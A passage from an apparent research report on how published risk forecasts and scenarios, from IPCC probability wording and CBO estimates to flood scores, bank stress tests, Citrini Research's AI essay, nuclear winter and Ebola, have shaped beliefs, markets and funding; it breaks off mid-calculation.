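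| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales measure different things. Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A forecaster might also put the chance of some AI milestone at 50% because they have little idea when it will happen. IPCC writers may not use "about as likely as not" in the second case. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say so and give neither a probability nor a level of confidence.

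American intelligence agencies have a similar probability scale with different boundaries. On theirs, "very likely" means 80 to 95%, so an event with an 85% chance is "very likely" in an intelligence report but only "likely" in a climate report. An official who reads both could easily confuse the two scales.

AI forecasts would fit the IPCC's system badly. In its terms, the corrections to the AI 2027 model lowered the probability Lifland gave to an AI outdoing the best programmers by the end of 2027 from "about as likely as not" to "unlikely". But Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and hardly anyone would claim that much confidence in a model with such disputed assumptions. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would be more accurate, but it would do little to help a finance ministry choose a budget.

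The IPCC guidance is more useful for AI where it deals with extreme outcomes. It encourages authors to report unlikely outcomes that would be very harmful or irreversible, and to assess their certainty about a cause separately from their certainty about its effects. An AI report could then say that experts disagree about whether a system will escape human control, but are more confident about what would follow if one did.

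### How readers understand the words

Standard terms only work if readers understand them as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that almost 11,000 people gave usable responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey.

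In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the intended probabilities were. One sentence said that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent, which means a probability above 90%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took the phrase to mean around 70%.

Some participants could look up the terms in the IPCC's table, while others saw the numbers beside the words in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Printing the numbers in the sentence brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings and doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. It also made people's interpretations more similar across languages. The table alone was evidently not enough, so readers are likely to misunderstand the probabilities in an AI risk forecast that explains them only in an appendix.

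The IPCC could also change its definitions to match how people use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues based new boundaries on American participants' answers. Budescu reports that British and Australian readers' estimates matched these boundaries about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Most estimates still didn't match, and new definitions would make it harder to compare reports from different years.

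Adding numbers to verbal probabilities could make people more or less worried. If a report calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" and means 5%, readers who interpret the phrase as closer to 50% than intended might think of 20%. Printing "5%" beside it would correct them and could reduce their concern. For a danger the report calls "very likely", the same correction should increase concern. Since most participants were laypeople, the experiments don't show how well officials who regularly use such scales understand them.

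### One number or a range

Some official forecasts give no range. The economist Charles Manski calls this "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that isn't believable. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2019), he argues that researchers should be open about uncertainty both on principle and for practical reasons. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates what American bills would cost. In March 2010, the CBO and a congressional tax committee estimated that President Obama's health reform and a companion bill would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. They gave no range, though the result depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would react.

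The economist Alan Auerbach once wrote that analysts estimating the effects of tax changes could often honestly report a figure twice or half as large. If the health estimate was equally uncertain, the saving could have been anything from $69 billion to $276 billion. Manski proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high figure for each bill, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible results. The CBO could still name one number within that range where the budget rules require one.

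Much of Manski's case is that a government that acts as if it knows the answer has no reason to pay for research into the question, or to spread its money over several policies in case one fails. The aid survey gives some support to the point about research, because people who saw wide confidence intervals gave more money to further studies. Someone who wants governments to fund AI safety research may therefore have a practical reason to publish wide ranges, even if a single early date would get more attention.

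Douglas Elmendorf, then director of the CBO, explained at a conference in December 2014 that the budget process requires single figures and that most of the agency's models don't readily produce estimates of uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates* (Elmendorf, 2014) adds that ranges can confuse matters because "people tend to cite the part of a range they prefer".

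Allen Schick, a budget expert, told PBS (2009) that Washington "has no stomach for ranges". The CBO estimated that the likely effect of a $10.10 minimum wage ranged from a very slight fall in employment to a loss of one million jobs, with a central estimate of 500,000. A supporter could accurately cite the very slight fall, and an opponent the loss of one million jobs.

Experimental evidence supports Elmendorf's worry. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's worldviews affected which values in a range they thought most likely. People who were good with numbers were also affected. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, which suggests that forecasters who publish a range should also say which part of it is most likely.

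Ranges may also protect forecasters from blame. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) found that people looking back on a forecast blamed its source less, and thought the source more credible, when it had given a range of probabilities instead of a single one. AI forecasters, who often change their predicted dates, could benefit from this, but there is a risk that very wide ranges also protect bad forecasters.

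Manski finds little evidence that people in general can't cope with uncertainty, which is one defence of giving single figures. He accepts that some decisions need an agreed number, such as the population figures that determine how many seats each American state gets in Congress. But he argues that even then the people who produce the number should explain how uncertain it is.

The CBO now explains why its cost estimates are uncertain, but it still gives each estimate as a single figure, generally in the middle of the likely outcomes. Its guide to the estimates describes six common sources of uncertainty, including vague wording in bills and unpredictable behaviour (CBO, 2025). Manski commented on an early draft of the guide.

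Politicians can still choose the answer they like when several groups each publish a different single figure. Manski calls these conflicting figures "dueling certitudes", and AI forecasting could easily produce them. If one model gives 2029 and another 2045, officials can cite the earlier date to justify acting or the later one to justify waiting. Publishing more models would give them more dates to choose from. One range that covers all the models, with an explanation of why they differ, would make this selective citation easier to notice.

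Manski once praised the IPCC for its attention to uncertainty. But according to Northwestern University (2026), he now accuses both mainstream and contrarian scientists in the wider climate debate of claiming more certainty than the science supports, and proposes that governments treat climate policy like insurance. People insure their homes without knowing whether there will be a fire, and officials could likewise act without first settling on one forecast.

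### Testing AI forecasts on officials

No published study appears to have shown officials AI forecasts in different formats and measured their beliefs before and after. US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read AI 2027, but the reports don't show how he interpreted its probabilities. No published evaluation seems to have tested whether tabletop exercises, in which officials act out an imagined AI crisis, change what those officials later believe or fund.

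Researchers could model such a study on the Paris experiment. They could ask officials how likely AI is to reach some milestone by each of several dates, show them one forecast or several, and ask again. They could then have the officials divide a real sum of money between AI safety research, other precautions and unrelated programmes, as Vivalt and Coville did with aid. For a tabletop exercise, they could choose the players by lottery, as Kestin and Soares could have done with their audience at Harvard.

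Recruiting people who actually hold the jobs would be important. The business students in Rotterdam had studied the subject for months and were playing negotiators, yet they accepted the models' forecast more readily than the real negotiators did. An AI exercise that changes the minds of students or think-tank staff might have much less effect on a minister who has already taken a public position.

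## What people, banks and investors did after risk estimates were published

The aid officials in Vivalt and Coville's survey divided only a small sum of real money. Far more money moves when people buy houses, banks raise capital or investors sell shares. Records of these decisions show what people did after someone published a risk estimate, but not always why.

### Flood scores on house listings

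Between October 2020 and January 2021, the American property site Redfin ran an experiment on about 17.5 million users. It showed a random half of them a flood score from 1 (minimal risk) to 10 (extreme) for every home they looked at, along with the chance of a flood over the next 30 years. The scores came from a model by the nonprofit First Street Foundation. Redfin put them about two-thirds of the way down the page and didn't advertise them, and sellers didn't know about the experiment.

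*Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) found that, on average, the flood scores made no difference to users' searches, since most people were looking at fairly safe homes anyway. But registered users who had been looking at high-risk homes went on to view homes with flood scores 4.7% lower than those viewed by similar users who weren't shown the scores. By the ninth week, the gap was 11.8%.

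The effect on purchases was much larger. Among people who had started with high-risk homes, those who saw the scores bid on homes that scored 57% lower and bought homes that scored 59% lower. They were about as likely to make an offer as before, but on a different house. The estimate for bids has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller than 57%. Even so, this is unusually good evidence that a published model changed an expensive decision. Fairweather works for Redfin, which has an interest in showing its information is useful, but the random assignment makes the comparison fair.

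The scores had the most effect when they gave people new information, as with homes that First Street rated as risky but federal flood maps did not. Users from places that had voted for Donald Trump responded about as much as those from places that had voted for Joe Biden, and people browsing from recently flooded counties responded no more than others. Buyers evidently didn't need a recent flood to act on a forecast of one, which should encourage people who publish models of unfamiliar risks. But the finding may not carry over to those risks, because everyone knows that floods happen and a buyer can avoid one by choosing another house.

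Prices changed too. By chance, some homes had more viewers who could see the scores than others, and Fairweather and colleagues used this variation to estimate the effect on prices. They estimate that if every Redfin viewer had seen the scores, high-risk homes away from the waterfront would have sold for $6,800 less relative to the asking price, or 1.7% of their value. The experiment covered at most about 8% of the market (40% of the users of a site with a 20% share), so they divide 1.7% by 0.08 and suggest a fall of about 21% if all buyers were informed. This assumes that each extra informed buyer lowers the price by the same amount. That is doubtful because the highest bidder sets the price, so one uninformed bidder could keep it high until nearly everyone knew about the risk.

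The flood-risk information helped buyers protect themselves, but it didn't fund flood defences. When an informed buyer avoids a risky house, someone else usually lives there. Similarly, people who respond to an AI forecast by saving more money or choosing a job that seems harder to automate take the risk seriously without doing anything to reduce it.

Owners have less reason than buyers to welcome such a forecast. Fairweather and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Conell-Price and Mulder in which homeowners who had underestimated their flood risk didn't change their beliefs when they saw First Street's estimate. Sellers and their agents can also try to get a forecast removed. The property site Zillow added First Street's scores in September 2024 and removed them from its listings in November 2025. *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals Limits of Data* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports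 that the real estate industry had complained. Redfin kept the scores, according to *Redfin To Continue Showing Climate Data on Listings Despite Zillow Rollback* (Online Marketplaces, 2025).

In RISMedia's *Zillow removes climate risk scores* (2025), the listing service CRMLS said that some homes had a very high projected chance of flooding although they hadn't flooded for decades. One such home is weak evidence against the model, because a home with a 3% chance of flooding each year has a 40% chance of staying dry for 30 years (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). If hundreds of such homes in different places had all stayed dry, that would be strong evidence against it. CRMLS accepted the 1–10 scores but objected to specific probabilities, which are the part of the forecast that anyone could check this way.

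### Sea-level maps that lowered concern

Local information about flooding can also reassure people. Mildenberger, Lubell and Hummel (2019) surveyed 2,201 residents of the San Francisco Bay Area and showed a random group a map of projected flooding in their own zip code. The 2035 Initiative's *Top-down maps of sea-level rise can undermine public concern*, a summary of the study, reports that people who saw the map were less concerned about sea-level rise than those who didn't. The drop was concentrated among people who already accepted climate science. It was smaller in places facing extreme flooding, but many people in zip codes with some projected flooding also became less concerned.

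Mildenberger and his colleagues suggest that the maps drew people's attention to whether water would reach their own homes and away from damage to roads, sewers and the local economy. Someone who vaguely expects the sea to ruin the whole region may be relieved to find their own street still dry on the map, and could become less concerned even if they believed every detail of the forecast.

This explanation is less convincing for people whose homes the map shows under water. A follow-up study recruited more than a thousand people living near projected flood boundaries in California, Virginia, New Jersey and Florida, and marked each person's home on the map with a red dot. Coast Reporter's *Are sea level rise maps sinking people's belief in climate change?* reports that concern fell inside and outside the flood zone. Mildenberger thinks a bird's-eye view of flooding 75 years from now may be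 too abstract. Concern rose when the team instead told people in the San Francisco area how much flooded roads would lengthen their commutes, by up to 20 minutes in some neighbourhoods. The 2035 Initiative's *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities* recommends testing such messages before paying for a large campaign.

In the 2019 experiment, the maps reduced people's concern but not their willingness to pay for adaptation, so a forecaster who measured only concern would have exaggerated the harm. However, participants only said what they would be willing to pay, and nobody had to pay it.

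The Redfin and map results may differ because house-hunters could compare homes and pick a safer one, while the people who saw the maps already had homes and had no such choice to make. The time period may also matter, since Redfin's scores covered the next 30 years, roughly the length of a mortgage. Redfin didn't measure whether buyers became more worried about floods in general, and a buyer can choose a safer house without becoming more worried.

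Great Basin Fire Science Exchange's *Personalized risk information and social comparisons on information-seeking behavior in the WUI* summarises a wildfire experiment that recorded what existing homeowners did after learning how risky their own property was. Those with the most dangerous properties became about five percentage points more likely to seek further information, and those with safer ones became about six points less likely. These changes are sizeable because only 13% of owners responded on average, according to Meldrum.

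An AI scenario that lists which jobs will go first may alarm people in those jobs, such as accountants, while reassuring others, such as plumbers. An extinction scenario is unlikely to reassure readers in this way because everyone is at risk, but readers also can't protect themselves as they could by buying a safer house.

### The 2009 bank stress tests

In one case, a published model led directly to a demand for money. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators estimated how the 19 largest bank holding companies would cope with a recession deeper than most forecasters expected. In this scenario, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010 and house prices fell by 22% during 2009. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, published by the Federal Reserve on May 7, 2009, estimated that the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years under these conditions.

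The regulators calculated that ten of the banks would have needed another $185 billion of capital at the end of 2008. The banks had since earned or arranged about $110 billion, which left about $75 billion to find. Bank of America still needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, the car lender GMAC $11.5 billion and Citigroup $5.5 billion. Each bank had a month to submit a plan and six months to carry it out. Nine of the ten did so without new government money, but the Treasury put another $3.8 billion into GMAC that December.

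Researchers used an event study to find out whether the results told investors anything new. For each bank, they subtracted the return that the market's movement would normally predict from the actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return when the market doesn't move. If α is zero, β is 1.5 and the market falls by 2%, the bank's shares should fall by 3%. If they fall by 7% instead, the abnormal return is −4%.

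Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors had mostly worked out in advance which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks whose capital gaps were larger than expected had more negative abnormal returns, so the exact numbers mattered to investors.

The harsh scenario in the bank stress tests put unemployment too low for 2009, at 8.9% against an actual average of 9.3%, and too high for 2010. The tests still worked, largely because regulators could order a bank to raise capital whether or not its managers believed the scenario. Regulators also gave each bank its own figure, so no bank could wait for the others to act.

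The Treasury's promise to supply any capital that a bank couldn't raise was just as important. Without that promise, investors might have abandoned a bank reported to be $10 billion short. European regulators published bank stress tests in July 2010 without a comparable common fund. The tests found that 7 of 91 banks needed a total of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's main banks passed, but a few months later the country needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. The missing fund wasn't the only problem, because the tests were also too lenient.

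AI scenarios have no legal force. AI 2027 described what a fictional company might do, but it couldn't require a real one to spend anything. It didn't set how much each developer or government should pay for safety research, and nobody had promised to cover the cost if a developer couldn't. A regulator could conceivably test every large AI company against the same scenario and order any that failed the test to spend more on security. Spending would then probably depend more on the regulator's powers than on how many people had read the scenario.

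### Citrini Research's AI scenario

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an AI scenario that many people blamed for a fall in share prices the next day. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". James van Geelen, who runs the firm, wrote it with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

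*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's scenario, in which AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which leads to further layoffs. Former high earners stop paying their mortgages, and software companies default on their debts because customers can build their own programs. American unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38%.

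On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1.0%. Some of the companies in the scenario did much worse:

| Company | Fall on February 23, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital One | 8.8% |
| American Express | 7.2% |
| Blackstone | 6.7% (during the day) |
| DoorDash | More than 6% |
| Mastercard | More than 5% |
| Salesforce | More than 3% |

Barchart's *Stocks finish sharply lower on trade uncertainty and AI disruption fears* attributed the falls in payment and delivery shares to the essay. The Edge Singapore also linked it to falls in Blackstone, Uber and Salesforce shares. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

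But a lot of other things happened that day. President Trump had announced over the weekend that he would raise a new global tariff from 10% to 15%. IBM fell by 13.1%, which *Stock Market Update* (2026) puts down to news that Anthropic's AI, Claude, could help modernise programs written in the old language COBOL. A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws was hurting cybersecurity companies. Investors were also worried about private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) because the fund manager Blue Owl was selling assets to pay clients who wanted their money back. The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) covers the tariffs, the security tool and a snowstorm that hit airline shares, but doesn't mention Citrini.

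Some of the named companies fell about as much as similar ones, or less. Salesforce fell by less than 4%, while a fund of software shares fell by 4.7%. Finviz's *Banks, Asset Manager Stocks Plunge On Private Credit Panic* reported that Blackstone fell by 6.7%, close to its rivals Apollo (6.6%) and Ares (6.3%). Blackstone had lost 16% over three trading days, so about 10% of its value had gone before the essay appeared. However, the scenario described trouble for software and private credit generally, so it could have lowered rivals' share prices too.

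The case that the essay caused the falls is stronger for card companies, which were less connected to the day's other news. *Stock Market Update* links the falls in American Express and Capital One to fears that AI would reduce spending by people with high incomes, a central part of the essay's plot. The timing is less clear. The essay had been public since Sunday, but Sosnick (2026) noted at the time that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before AI fears pushed it down. Perhaps many traders only came across the essay that morning.

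### What the share prices can measure

Even if the essay had caused the whole fall, the prices wouldn't show how many investors believed it. A share price depends on both how likely a bad event is and how much damage it would do. Suppose American Express had an abnormal return of −6% that day. If the scenario would halve the company's value, that return corresponds to a rise of 12 percentage points in the probability investors gave the scenario. If the scenario would cut the value by only 20%, the rise would be 30 points. For the whole market, a 1% fall in the S&P 500 corresponds to a rise of only 2.6 points if the scenario would reduce the index by 38%.

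Investors may have believed only part of the scenario. AI agents that shop around could cut card companies' fees without causing a depression, and this would lower Mastercard's value much more than the market's. Some people may also have sold because they expected others to sell, and they could have made money that way even if they thought the scenario was nonsense.

Prices over the following days could provide only limited evidence of the essay's effect. A quick recovery might mean that investors had stopped believing the essay, or that hurried selling had pushed prices too low. A lasting fall could reflect later news, such as the profit report that Nvidia, the most important AI chipmaker, was due to release that Wednesday. An event study of the named companies would need a comparison group with the same exposure to tariffs, private credit and AI, but unaffected by the essay. Such a group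 would be hard to find because the essay covered most businesses that AI might harm.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, which was written as live news of a Martian invasion. He repeated the familiar account that thousands of Americans panicked, but the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. The essay's effect on the market may have been exaggerated too, a parallel Krugman did not intend, because a crash caused by an essay is a more appealing story than a Monday fall with several causes.

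Citrini's scenario got attention. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reported that debates long familiar to technologists and economists were now reaching more people, with the risks presented as near-term instead of as a distant dystopia. The scenario also drew a detailed rebuttal within days from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Flight pointed out that economists struggle to forecast employment even two months ahead. He also cited an 11% rise in job adverts for software engineers over the previous year, and surveys showing that daily use of AI at work was stable.

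Flight mainly argued that businesses won't necessarily adopt AI at an ever faster rate just because it can improve itself. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office workers would also need far more computing power, which would push up its price. Once the computing for a task costs more than a person does, companies have no reason to replace the person. Income also doesn't disappear when wages fall, because someone spends, invests or pays tax on the extra profits. Flight argued that demand would collapse as Citrini described only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing.

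The last argument is the strongest, because it applies however capable AI becomes. The figures on job adverts are weaker evidence, since they describe early 2026, and most of the scenario takes place later. The limit on computing power could be temporary if chips get cheaper. Tyler Cowen, who had once asked for a model of AI catastrophe, was among the critics who sided with Citadel, according to Lichtenberg. On the other side, the investor Paul Kedrosky pointed to the early Industrial Revolution, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. A repeat of that pattern could hurt workers badly for decades without the financial crash in the scenario.

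Citrini's essay was an imperfect scenario that drew quick, specific criticism, much as supporters of publishing such models hope. If it also affected investment, it did so by leading people to sell shares. Selling American Express shares protects the seller against one possible future but does not fund retraining or AI safety research.

### False alarms

If forecasters disagree widely about when an AI risk will arrive, most warnings that give a date will prove wrong, so it matters whether people stop listening after a false alarm. The best evidence comes from weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004. It calculated each area's false-alarm ratio, which is the share of tornado warnings that were not followed by a tornado. About three-quarters of American warnings were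 false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for other differences, such as the strength of the tornado. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. The study counted casualties, not people who ignored a warning, so it does not directly test the obvious explanation that people who have repeatedly sheltered for nothing are less likely to shelter again. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis missed.

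In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants read a series of overnight forecasts and decided each time whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. A computer program advised them, and it gave some groups more false alarms than others. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions. Slightly reducing the rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing led them to follow it more often and make better decisions.

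Probabilities help because a sensible warning can be wrong most of the time. Suppose salting the roads costs $1,000 and untreated ice costs $6,000. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six, so at a 20% chance the right advice is to salt, even though four out of five such nights will have no ice. Those four nights look like mistakes to someone who hears only "salt the roads", but someone who also hears "20%" can see that the forecasts were accurate.

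The advice to state probabilities probably carries over to AI. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in each of the next five years is also giving a 59% chance that none occurs in that time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If none occurs, readers who remember only the warning will probably consider it a false alarm. The same could happen to a scenario with a single year in its title, even if its authors gave a wide range elsewhere and later revised their dates.

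The size of the false-alarm effect probably doesn't carry over from tornadoes to AI. People in tornado country hear many warnings, and sometimes a tornado comes, so they can learn how far to trust the forecasts. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio for AI takeovers. A few predicted takeover dates that pass without incident might do less damage than repeated false tornado warnings, because readers hear them years apart. They might also do more, because no real takeover has ever proved a forecaster right. Forecasts of smaller events, such as when AI will complete a certain kind of task or how often it will escape its test environment, would give readers a record to judge. That record would be only partial evidence about catastrophe, since someone can predict AI's abilities well and still be wrong about what it will do with them.

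## Single influential models: world growth, nuclear winter, Ebola and asteroids

Tornado warnings are frequent enough for researchers to count the false alarms, but most risk models appear only once, so researchers have to trace what followed each one. Critics have called three famous models, of world growth, nuclear winter and Ebola, false alarms. In the fourth case, the danger from asteroids, few scientists dispute the basic estimates, yet NASA spent very little on the problem for years.

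### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 a team led by Dennis Meadows at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a short book, *The Limits to Growth*. According to Wikipedia's *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome, a private group of business leaders, scientists and officials, commissioned it. The forecasts came from a computer model called World3. According to Wikipedia's *World3*, Meadows and 16 researchers created the model. They extended an earlier model by the engineer Jay Forrester.

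World3 simulates population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Factories produce goods, and some of the output goes into building more factories, so industry grows exponentially. As mines run low, each tonne of metal takes more machinery to extract, which leaves less for new factories. Eventually industry shrinks, farms that depend on it produce less food, and death rates rise. In a run with no change of policy, growth turned into collapse before 2100. In a run with doubled resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Stabilising both population and industry from 1975 prevented collapse, but starting the same policies in 2000 did not.

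Some of the argument needs no computer. Suppose a reserve would last s years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate r each year. Adding up the growing amounts until they equal the reserve gives a lifetime of

T = ln(1 + rs)/r

The book used chromium as an example. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the current rate of use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. With the same growth, five times the reserves would have lasted 154 years. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* reports the complaint that World3 was needlessly complicated if the aim was only to show that exponential growth can't continue forever.

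The model's main weakness was that it allowed little for prices and invention. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people recycle it, look for new deposits or use something else. In a rebuttal, *Models of Doom*, a group at the University of Sussex added small, steady improvements in resource supply and pollution control to World3 and found that these could delay the collapse. This showed that the forecast depended heavily on one assumption, though nobody knew whether such improvements could continue for a century.

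The economist William Nordhaus made a related objection in "Measurement without Data", his 1973 attack on Forrester's earlier model. A defender of the book on the website Resilience replies that Nordhaus didn't understand how complex systems behave, and that they can crash instead of changing smoothly. Later data haven't settled the argument. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared several World3 scenarios with what had happened since. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, but the differences between scenarios were rarely big. A scenario that ends in collapse can look much like one that doesn't while both still show growth.

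The book sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist. Nordhaus (1992) wrote in *Lethal Model 2* that it had captured the popular imagination and convinced many people that unlimited growth was over, but that such concerns receded in the 1970s and early 1980s, when more immediate economic problems took over. This is roughly the cycle Downs described in the year the book came out.

It is hard to find a public budget that exists because of the book. The United Nations founded its environment programme in 1972, but the programme came out of a conference that the UN had been preparing since 1968. American spending on energy research rose sharply after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, but the embargo was a good reason to spend more with or without World3.

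One likely reason is that the book didn't propose anything a ministry could fund. It recommended ending growth, which would have reduced voters' incomes, and no agency was an obvious choice to carry that out. Economists' criticism may also have put finance ministries off, and the recession of the mid-1970s made growth seem more valuable. A book that sold as well but proposed a modest research plan with a budget might have done better, though one case isn't enough to establish that.

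### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published a study of the smoke that fires would produce after a nuclear war. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) describes how Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist, read it and realised that the loss of sunlight could make temperatures fall severely. Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists then worked out the effect in a paper known by their initials, TTAPS, which the journal *Science* published in December 1983.

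The smoke calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Multiply the area that burns by the fuel in each square metre, the share of it that burns, and the smoke that each kilogram of burnt fuel gives off.
2. Subtract the smoke that rain soon washes out.
3. Spread the rest over the affected part of the globe and multiply the mass above each square metre by how strongly the smoke blocks light. The result is the optical depth, τ.
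4. The share of direct sunlight that reaches the ground is e^−τ.

At an optical depth of 1, 37% of direct sunlight reaches the ground. If three of the inputs multiplied to get that figure could each be half or twice the best guess, the optical depth could be anywhere from one-eighth to 8, and the ground could get anywhere from 88% to 0.03% of direct sunlight. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986) found that the real estimates also varied so widely that the effects on the climate could be either comparatively minor or massive.

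The TTAPS team had also simplified the atmosphere to a single column of air, without winds or the warmth of the oceans. In their main scenario, inland temperatures fell to around −25°C. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model with oceans and found much milder and shorter cooling. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they concluded that the apocalyptic version of the theory was now very improbable, though they still expected serious harm.

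By then the apocalyptic version was famous. Sagan had described it in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, on October 30, 1983, almost eight weeks before the scientific paper appeared. A public conference in Washington followed the next day. Sagan (1983) opened an article in *Foreign Affairs* by accepting that apocalyptic predictions need a higher standard of evidence. In it he also raised the possibility of human extinction and, as Reason reports, called for the world to cut its nuclear weapons to fewer than 1,000.

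Some scientists thought he had failed his own test. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a blog hostile to the theory, quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science" to the public he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity.

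The post also contrasts the original −25°C with a later, single-digit estimate of cooling by the climatologist Alan Robock. This is a poor comparison, because temperatures would fall much further inland than the global average. In 2007 Robock and two colleagues estimated that a full-scale war would cool the world by 7 to 8°C on average, and large parts of North America by more than 20°C. So the 1986 downgrade didn't settle the question, though many people who remember the controversy may still think it did.

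That same autumn, on November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The film showed blast, fire and radiation, not a changed climate, but Sagan explained nuclear winter in a televised discussion straight afterwards. The political scientist William Adams and his colleagues polled Americans just before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear policy. Weeks of publicity could have moved opinion before the first poll, and many people already feared nuclear war. Still, the result suggests that the size of a vivid scenario's audience is a poor measure of its influence.

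President Ronald Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of missiles. Nobody can say how much the film contributed to the treaty, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between and wanted to cut military spending.

The most direct response to the nuclear winter model was funding for research. Science Musings (1986) describes how the Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department set fire to 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke to measure how much light it blocked. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* cites a March 1986 report on the theory's uncertainties by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors. This spending went towards testing the model, and very little of it could have made a war less likely. Similarly,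 aid officials in Vivalt and Coville's survey gave more to research after seeing wide confidence intervals.

Sagan's own proposal failed. The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at more than 60,000 in 1986 and is still about 12,000. The end of the Cold War explains most of that reduction. It is also hard to attribute much of the public concern about nuclear weapons to nuclear winter. About a million people marched against the weapons in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze in May 1983, months before Sagan's article.

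Four decades later, Congress asked the US National Academies to look at the question again. Their 2025 report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, followed the chain from explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food supplies. It found large uncertainties, including how much fuel would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Researchers had burned a forest in 1986 to measure some of these same quantities. Evidently, a famous model doesn't guarantee steady funding, even for research into its own assumptions.

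### The 2014 Ebola projection

The Ebola forecast is better evidence because it had a date and Congress voted a specific sum less than three months after it appeared. On September 23, 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by January 20, 2015. The World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 3,685 cases in all of West Africa by the end of August.

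Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, explain the spreadsheet model behind the number. It sorts patients into three groups. In each day of a six-day illness, someone at home without isolation infects 0.3 other people on average, someone in safer conditions at home 0.03, and someone in a treatment unit 0.02. In late August about 10% of Liberian patients were in treatment units and 8% were in safer conditions at home. The average patient therefore infected

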